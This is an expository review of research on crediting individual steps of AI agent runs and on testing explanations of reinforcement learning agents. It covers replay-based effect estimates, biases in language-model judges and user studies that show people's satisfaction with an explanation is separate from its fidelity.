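People who review an agent's work usually mark steps that look wrong, but a step can be wrong without affecting the result. Suppose a coding agent opens the wrong file, notices, and opens the right one. A reviewer would reasonably mark the first step as a mistake, although the agent would have reached the same result without it. In *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue that whether a step is defective is a separate question from whether it affects the outcome. Even if reviewers consistently agree that a step is defective, it may have no identifiable effect.

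They studied 499 runs in which an agent had to find the files that needed changing to resolve a reported problem. The outcome was the share of those files that it found. To measure the effect of a stretch of steps, they estimated the expected outcome before and after it and took the difference, as in the subtraction that isolates each step's effect in a failed run. These differences add up to the final outcome minus the outcome expected at the start.

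The researchers chose 190 points in 38 of the runs and replayed the agent eight times from each. This took 1,901 replays and 12.7 hours. About 5% of the 190 effects were statistically significant at the usual 5% level, as we would expect if none were real. None were significant after correction for the number of tests.

This doesn't show that the steps had no effect. If an outcome is either success or failure and the chance of each is near 50%, the difference between two averages of eight has a standard error of 0.25. An effect would have to be about 0.5 to be significant even before the correction. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would require 200 replays at each point, or 38,000 in total, which would take more than 250 hours at the same speed. He and colleagues describe the result as a limit on what researchers can measure with reasonable resources.

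Many of the effects really do seem to have been small. At about half of the points, all the replays gave the same result, so the outcome no longer seemed to depend much on what the agent did next. The amount of variation depended mainly on the task, while the position of the step and the type of tool made no clear difference. When a task is very easy or very hard, any single step can do little to change the result.

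The training results from forked software tasks don't contradict this, because the errors in individual credits average out over thousands of runs.

### Judges that can see what happened next

He and colleagues also tested how language models assign blame when they act as judges. They gave the same judge the same instructions and changed only whether it could see the steps after the one it was assessing. With the later steps visible, the blame moved to a later step in 59 of 70 runs. The average shift was 0.54 of the run's length. Two other judges showed similar shifts on a smaller set of runs.

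When the judge could see the whole run, 90% of the steps it chose opened or revealed a correct file, compared with 41% of all steps. He et al. conclude that the judge was picking steps relevant to the topic, not necessarily ones that changed the outcome. They regard its use of later steps as a bias, because an action's effect on the chance of success depends only on the situation when the agent took it.

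That is right for a contribution score, but for a developer who wants to know why a particular run failed, later steps are legitimate evidence. If an agent makes a mistake at step 3 and repairs it at step 7, a judge that can't see step 7 might blame the wrong error. Who&When is about explaining failures of this kind, so its annotators need the whole record. The experiment shows that a judge's answer depends heavily on which steps it can see. It can't show which answer is correct, because the replays didn't identify the true cause in any run.

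### Deleting what a search agent has read

The information an agent receives can matter as much as its actions. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) studied an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia up to four times and reading up to ten paragraphs after each search. They deleted each paragraph the agent read, one at a time, and replayed the rest of the run. They analyzed 23,322 deletions across 1,000 questions. The agent was based on Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model.

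In one question, the agent had to find the party of a governor of Hawaii who was described but not named. It first found a paragraph that identified the governor as Linda Lingle but didn't mention any party. The paragraph didn't answer the question by itself, but it gave the agent a name to search for, and the next search found the party. The researchers call a paragraph like this "bridge evidence".

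Each paragraph's effect in the replay was practically unrelated to its usefulness to a model that sees only the question and that paragraph (the correlation was −0.026). A search engine trained to return paragraphs that answer the question directly may therefore not return the ones that help an agent.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report that 35.7% of the paragraphs were bridge evidence, meaning that the agent needed them although they looked useless by themselves. They warn against giving this figure much weight. Only 3.3% of paragraphs looked useful by themselves, and 36.9% scored as needed in the replays. If the two properties were unrelated, we would expect 0.967 × 0.369, or about 35.6%, to be bridge evidence. When they repeated the analysis with search-engine scores as the measure of usefulness, the share was 27.2%, again almost exactly what we would expect if the properties were unrelated.

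The way they define "needed" also makes the share look larger. Their score combines the change in the quality of the answer, the change in the quality of the next search and the number of extra turns. With their scaling, it equals

1.4 + (loss in answer quality)/2 + (loss in search quality)/2 + (extra turns)/5

A paragraph counts as needed if its score is above 1.4. If deleting it makes the agent take one extra turn and changes nothing else, the score is 1.6. If deleting it adds one turn but improves the answer by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the score is 1.45, so the paragraph still counts as needed although the agent answered better without it.

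The median change was zero on all three measures. On average, deleting a paragraph slightly improved the answer (by 0.02) and the next search (by 0.05). Individual changes varied widely in both directions, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 for each. Some of these paragraphs were surely important, as in the Hawaii example, but some of the variation may come from the agent reacting unpredictably to any change in its input. The researchers switched off random sampling and replayed each deletion only once, so they can't separate the effect of a paragraph's content from this unpredictability.

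As a placebo test, the researchers could shuffle the paragraphs or swap one irrelevant paragraph for another, and count how often the answer changes. If these edits changed the answer nearly as often as deletions did, most of the apparent effects would reflect the agent's instability and not the content it read.

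## Explaining contribution in the user's own concepts

A contribution score can be correct and still mislead the user. The user asks a question in everyday terms, a program turns the question into a condition it can check, and the user then has to interpret the answer. Mistakes can happen at every stage, and more rollouts don't fix them.

### Where the meaning can get lost

The condition the program checks may not match what the user means. Suppose a customer asks whether taking the bridge helped their parcel arrive, and the program checks for "parcel at the house". The parcel reaches the house with probability 0.9 by the bridge and 0.6 by the ford, so the bridge scores 0.3 against the ford. But the customer meant an unbroken parcel, and the bridge breaks 40% of the parcels that cross it, while the ford breaks none. The chance of an unbroken delivery is then 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 by the bridge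 and 0.6 by the ford, so the bridge's score should be −0.06. HXP and similar methods take the user's condition as given, so they can't detect this problem.

Even a well-chosen condition may be hard to check. If the states are camera images, the program usually needs a trained classifier to decide whether the parcel has arrived. Suppose the classifier detects 90% of deliveries and wrongly reports a delivery in 10% of failures. It would then report success on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of bridge trips and 58% of ford trips, which lowers the score from 0.3 to 0.24. If we know the error rates, we can correct the score by dividing it by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Errors that depend on the action are more dangerous. If mud from the ford makes the classifier miss half of the deliveries on that route, the ford's apparent success rate falls to 34% and the bridge's score rises to 0.48.

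Finally, the user may misread a correct answer. They may take a score of 0.3 to mean a 30% chance of delivery, or think it compares the bridge with staying at home when it compares the bridge with the ford. We can find out how people interpret such statements only by testing the statements with them.

### Asking why the agent didn't do something else

*Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni et al., 2020) presents a method for users who can't read the agent's internal representation of its task. The user proposes an alternative to the agent's plan, called the foil. The system simulates the foil and explains why it fails or costs more than the original plan. In the terms used so far, the user chooses the comparison action by proposing the foil.

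For example, in a modified version of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player has to reach a key, the agent's plan is to jump over a skull, at a total cost of 20. If the user asks why it didn't walk left, the explanation is that walking left is only possible when there is no skull on the left. If they ask why it didn't attack the skull, the explanation is that attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500.

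The user supplies the concepts, such as "skull on the left", and the system trains a yes-or-no classifier for each one from examples. It then finds a missing precondition as follows:

1. It lists the concepts that are false in the state where the foil failed.
2. It takes random walks from states in the plan or the foil and collects states where the failed action would work.
3. It drops any concept that is false in one of those states, because the action evidently doesn't need it.
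4. If no concepts are left, it reports that the user's vocabulary can't explain the failure.

To explain why the foil costs more than the agent's plan, the system finds the lowest cost it has observed for an action when certain concepts are true. It looks for small sets of concepts whose lowest costs, added up over the foil, exceed the cost of the agent's plan. "At least 500" therefore means that the action cost 500 or more in every sampled state where the concepts were true, but it could still cost less in a state that wasn't sampled.

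### Calculating the confidence

Let q be the probability that a concept is a precondition of the action, and let p be the share of all sampled states in which the concept is true. Each time the action works in a state where the concept is true, the probability becomes

q′ = q / (q + p(1 − q))

A precondition must be true whenever the action works, while an unrelated concept is true with probability p. The formula assumes that p is the same whether or not the action works.

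Rare concepts give the strongest evidence. If q starts at 0.5 and the concept is true in 20% of states, two observations raise q to 0.96. If the concept is true in 90% of states, ten observations raise q only to 0.74.

If the classifier were perfect, a single state in which the action works without the concept would reduce q to 0. Sreedharan and colleagues allow for classifier mistakes. Suppose the classifier is right 99% of the time, whether the concept is true or false, and p is 0.9. The table shows how one reading changes the odds, q/(1 − q), when the action works.

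| Reading | Probability if the concept is a precondition | Probability if it is unrelated | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept true | 0.99 | 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892 | 1.11 |
| Concept false | 0.01 | 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.108 | 0.093 |

If q starts at 0.5 and the concept reads as true 20 times in a row, q rises to 0.89. If one of the 20 readings is false, q is 0.40, and it takes another 25 true readings to raise it to 0.90. One false reading therefore lowers q a lot, but it is no longer conclusive.

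The calculation treats the classifier's errors as independent. If the classifier always fails to detect the skull when a ladder is behind it, a hundred samples of that scene will repeat the same error, and the formula will count each sample as new evidence.

### Tests on two games

For *Montezuma's Revenge*, Sreedharan and colleagues wrote four failing foils and ten concepts for each of two screens, then added the opposite of every concept. Their classifiers were 99.72% accurate on average, but some missed concepts that were present, which eliminated the correct precondition. The researchers then switched to the probabilistic version, which found the expected precondition for all four foils within 500 samples.

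The program's confidence was about 0.5 for the three foils on the first screen and 0.86 for the fourth. The first three explanations depended on concepts such as "not on a rope", which are true almost everywhere and so provide little evidence. The program chose them because it had eliminated all the others. Elimination provides limited support, because a concept that is true in 99.95% of states has a 95% chance of surviving 100 samples even if the action doesn't depend on it. If the real reason isn't in the vocabulary, such a concept could be the only one left, and the user would get a wrong explanation instead of a warning that the vocabulary is incomplete. A confidence threshold would help, but one of 0.9 would also have rejected all four correct explanations.

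The other tests used variants of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. In one variant, each push carried a penalty of 10 instead of 1 unless the player had first turned on a switch. In the other, pushing from pink cells carried a penalty of 10. Thirteen students who didn't know the research played the games and described the concepts they considered relevant. The system again found the expected explanations, with an average confidence above 0.99 for the penalties.

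Because students rather than the researchers supplied the words, this comes closer to testing whether the system can use a user's own concepts. But the researchers grouped similar descriptions, dropped four they couldn't make sense of, and wrote a script to recognize each of the rest. The classifiers' accuracy of over 99% measures how well they agree with those scripts, not whether the scripts captured what the students meant.

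Sreedharan and colleagues then ran two kinds of user study. The first measured approval of the explanations, and 19 of 20 participants preferred one that named the missing precondition to one that only pointed out the failed action. For costs, the number who preferred the explanation that used the concepts is 16 of 20 in the main results but 14 in the appendix. Of these, only 16 would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

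The second study measured how well people understood the game. Participants played the Sokoban variant with the switch, and each time they tried to push a box without turning the switch on, they saw an explanation and had to start again. One group saw the missing precondition, and the other saw a saliency map, an image that highlights the areas that most influenced an agent's decision. The first group took 44 seconds on average to finish, and the second took 134. Naming the switch helped, but a handwritten hint would have helped just as much, because the study only tested whether people could use the information. It did not test whether the system had found the agent's reasons.

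### What people could do after an explanation

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) tested whether explanations help people predict what an agent will do. Its "action influence model" is a structural causal model in which each arrow between variables is labelled with an action. In the strategy game *StarCraft II*, for example, the action of training soldiers links the number of barracks to the number of soldiers. The researchers draw the arrows by hand, and a program learns the equations while the agent trains.

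To explain an action, the program follows the arrows to the variables that earn rewards and reports the first and last links. To explain why the agent didn't take another action, it compares the chains for the two actions and reports the differences. For example, its explanation for why the agent didn't build barracks is that more supply depots are more desirable, because the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings. This explanation gives the action's purpose but not the size of its contribution.

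The study divided 120 participants equally among four conditions. Participants watched clips of the agent playing and could ask why it did or didn't take an action. They then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. People who saw the causal explanations got about 5.5 predictions right, compared with 4.2 for people who saw no explanations and 4.5 for people told only which variables the action was likely to increase. Both differences were significant. People who saw a more detailed version of the causal explanations averaged 5.1, which was not significantly better than no explanation.

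This is direct evidence of better understanding, but participants' own ratings of how well they understood the agent didn't differ significantly between the causal explanations and the ones about variables. They did rate the causal explanations higher for completeness, satisfaction and sufficient detail. None of the four measures of trust differed significantly between the two kinds of explanation. Madumal and colleagues suggest that the agent may not have been a trustworthy player, in which case a good explanation should not have increased trust.

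In *State2Explanation*, Das, Chernova and Kim (2023) measured whether explanations improve people's own play. Their program learns to match game situations with sentences about expert-defined concepts. In Connect Four, for example, it might recommend a column because the move "provides center dominance and creates a three-in-a-row". Participants played three scored games, then played against a trained agent with explanations, then played three more scored games.

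In a Connect Four study with 75 participants, those who saw these explanations improved significantly more than those who saw no information, only the agent's move, or the move with its estimated value. In a study with 105 participants using Lunar Lander, a spacecraft game, the same kind of explanation didn't help until the program left out less urgent concepts and grouped repeated actions together.

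The study therefore measured how well participants played the game, not whether they approved of the explanations or understood the agent. It scored them with the reward functions that the researchers used to train agents. In Connect Four, these functions give points for the concepts in the explanations, so participants could improve their scores by making more of the recommended kinds of moves without winning more often.

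The Connect Four program also retrieved the wrong explanation 13.9% of the time, yet participants who saw its explanations improved about as much as those who saw only correct ones. Das and colleagues take this as a sign that the errors did little harm. But it also means we can't judge from better play whether the explanations were accurate, especially with only about 15 people in each group. A move can create a three-in-a-row even if the agent chose it for a different reason.

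### What people thought of an explanation

Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022) ran a user study on robots that report their probability of success, published as *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*. They showed 183 people eight robot actions, each explained by either a probability of success or an action value. Participants rated how useful the explanation was, from 0 to 10.

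The 84 people with little knowledge of machine learning rated explanations based on probabilities 7.56 on average and those based on action values 1.94. The 22 experts gave average ratings of 8.36 and 7.33. Non-experts also preferred explanations that compared two actions over those that described only one. The statistical tests compare each type of explanation with the middle of the scale, not with each other, but a gap of more than five points among non-experts is hard to dismiss.

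These ratings measure only approval. Cruz and colleagues didn't test whether participants understood the robot or whether its probabilities were right. In one scenario, a robot explains that it went left because that gives it a 95.8% chance of reaching a table, compared with 89.7% for going right. The alternative explanation gives action values of 0.744 for left and 0.621 for right. The researchers' formula for turning values into probabilities converts these to 93.6% and 89.7%, so the 95.8% doesn't match. It may have come from a different estimate, but participants had no way of knowing where it came from.

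*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents CEMA, a system that explains the decisions of self-driving cars. CEMA goes back to a moment before the decision and simulates 100 ways the traffic could have developed. It then compares the average results of the simulations where the car took the action with those where it didn't. A second analysis finds which behaviors of other vehicles best predict the action. For example, its explanation for a lane change is that changing lanes shortens the trip because the vehicle in front will be slower.

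The first comparison resembles a contribution score for travel time, but CEMA doesn't force the action. Suppose a trip takes 30 seconds behind a fast vehicle. Behind a slow one, it takes 40 seconds if the car stays in its lane and 35 if it changes lanes. If the car changes lanes only behind slow vehicles, its trips will average 35 seconds with a lane change and 30 without. Changing lanes will then seem to add five seconds, even though it saves five seconds behind a slow vehicle. Forcing both actions in the same simulated traffic would avoid this confounding.

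CEMA's explanations agreed with those of experts in four driving scenarios, and it still found the main causes when the researchers raised the number of vehicles to 20. In a separate user study, 200 people rated CEMA's explanations alongside the best ones other participants had written. When they didn't know which explanations came from CEMA, they rated the human ones 0.22 points lower on a five-point scale.

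Trust in self-driving cars was also slightly higher among people who answered the trust questions after reading the explanations. But only 5 of the 30 explanations for each scenario came from CEMA, so CEMA may not have caused the difference. People who rated CEMA's explanations highly also reported more trust, though they may have viewed such cars more favorably from the start. The study measured approval and trust but did not test whether people understood the car.

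### When feeling informed and being informed come apart

In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that users' ratings of an explanation show what they think of it but not whether it works. They recommend asking people to predict an agent's next action, goal or next subgoal, or to identify what would have to change for the agent to act differently.

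Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) ran one of these tests in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained agents to play *Ms. Pac-Man* with four goals, including survival and losing a life as fast as possible. One hundred people then tried to work out an agent's goal from an explanation, a task in which guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Correct goal | Self-rated understanding, 1 to 5 |
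|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from the agent's training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the agent's rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the sentence about the next action almost as well as the video, but they identified the goal little better with it than with no information at all. When they were "very confident" in an answer based on that sentence, they were right only 21% of the time. The sentence was true but lacked the information they needed to identify the goal, and they failed to notice. The reward forecast got the lowest rating but the second-highest accuracy, mostly because negative rewards made it easy to identify the agent that was trying to lose a life.

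None of these explanations used the participants' own concepts, and using them could make the problem better or worse. Familiar words are easier to follow, but Sreedharan and colleagues warn that explanations built from a user's concepts can also appeal to their existing beliefs. Someone who already suspects the skull is likely to accept an explanation that names it, whether or not the explanation is correct. Users' satisfaction depends on qualities they can see, such as whether an explanation is clear, short and plausible, but they usually can't see what drives the agent or the outcome, so they can't judge the explanation's fidelity.

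*FaCT* (2025) presents a method that traces each of an image classifier's decisions to concepts inside the model, but notes that a faithful explanation doesn't guarantee that people can interpret those concepts.

### Checking fidelity without asking users

Fidelity can be tested by checking how much of a model's behavior can be reproduced from the explanation alone. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) does this for classifiers by building a substitute model from the explanation and measuring how far its outputs are from the original's. Madumal and colleagues had done something similar for agents before their user study. Their causal model predicted the agent's next action 94.7% of the time in *StarCraft II*, but only 57% of the time for a simulated two-legged walker, so an explanation drawn from the walker's causal model would be incomplete.

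An explanation can predict behavior well without being faithful. If a courier avoids the ford whenever it rains, we can predict its route equally well from the rain or from the water level. To find out which one it responds to, we have to change one while holding the other fixed.

Another approach is to look for the concept inside the agent. As a first step, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of a neural network that plays Sokoban. The probes test whether the network represents which squares the agent will step on and which way it will push the boxes. A network can represent a concept without using it, so a probe alone can't show that the concept influences the agent's choices.

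*Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) selects human-interpretable concepts by their relevance to the agent's decisions. A classifier may detect "wall on the left" perfectly, but the concept doesn't explain the agent's action if the agent would act the same way without the wall. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) describes agents by logical rules and proposes measures that don't depend on users, such as how well the agent's policy for a particular action generalizes. Such measures can't show whether people misread the rules.

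In AXIS, a successor to CEMA, a language model explains a driving decision after running its own simulations, for example to see what would happen without a certain vehicle. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) reports separate scores for preference, perceived correctness, and accuracy in predicting goals and actions. Accuracy in predicting goals rose by 23% for four of the five language models tested. But the evaluator was also a language model, so we don't yet know whether people would make the same inferences.

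### What a test of both would need

To test an explanation for both satisfaction and fidelity, we need an agent whose reasons we know. Suppose we train one courier to keep parcels dry and another to take the shortest route, and on most days both take the bridge. A courier can learn something other than what we meant its rewards to teach, so we first confirm their reasons by changing only the water level or only the distance and checking whether their routes change.

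Each participant then watches one courier and reads either the correct explanation for it or the one for the other courier. The two explanations should be equally long and plausible. Participants rate the explanation and predict the courier's route on a day when the ford is wet but shorter, so that the two couriers would choose differently. Ordinary days wouldn't work for the test, because either explanation would lead participants to predict the bridge. If both explanations get the same ratings but only the correct one leads to good predictions, satisfaction ratings don't measure fidelity in this case.

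To test the concepts, we should also measure the water in some pictures of the ford and have participants label each picture as wet or dry before they read anything. If their labels match the classifier but not the measurements, the predicate doesn't match what they mean by "wet". If their labels match the measurements but not the classifier, the classifier is wrong. If all three agree and the explanation is correct, but participants still predict the wrong route, they have probably misread the explanation.

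Such a study needs about 385 answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to 60% correct predictions. It needs more if each person gives several answers, because one person's answers tend to be alike.

Contribution scores describe how actions affect the outcome, so asking participants to predict the agent's next action isn't a sufficient test. Participants could instead look at a failed run with its scores and choose one action to replace. Researchers would then use rollouts to estimate how much that replacement raises the chance of success, and compare the result with that of replacements chosen by people who saw the same run without scores.
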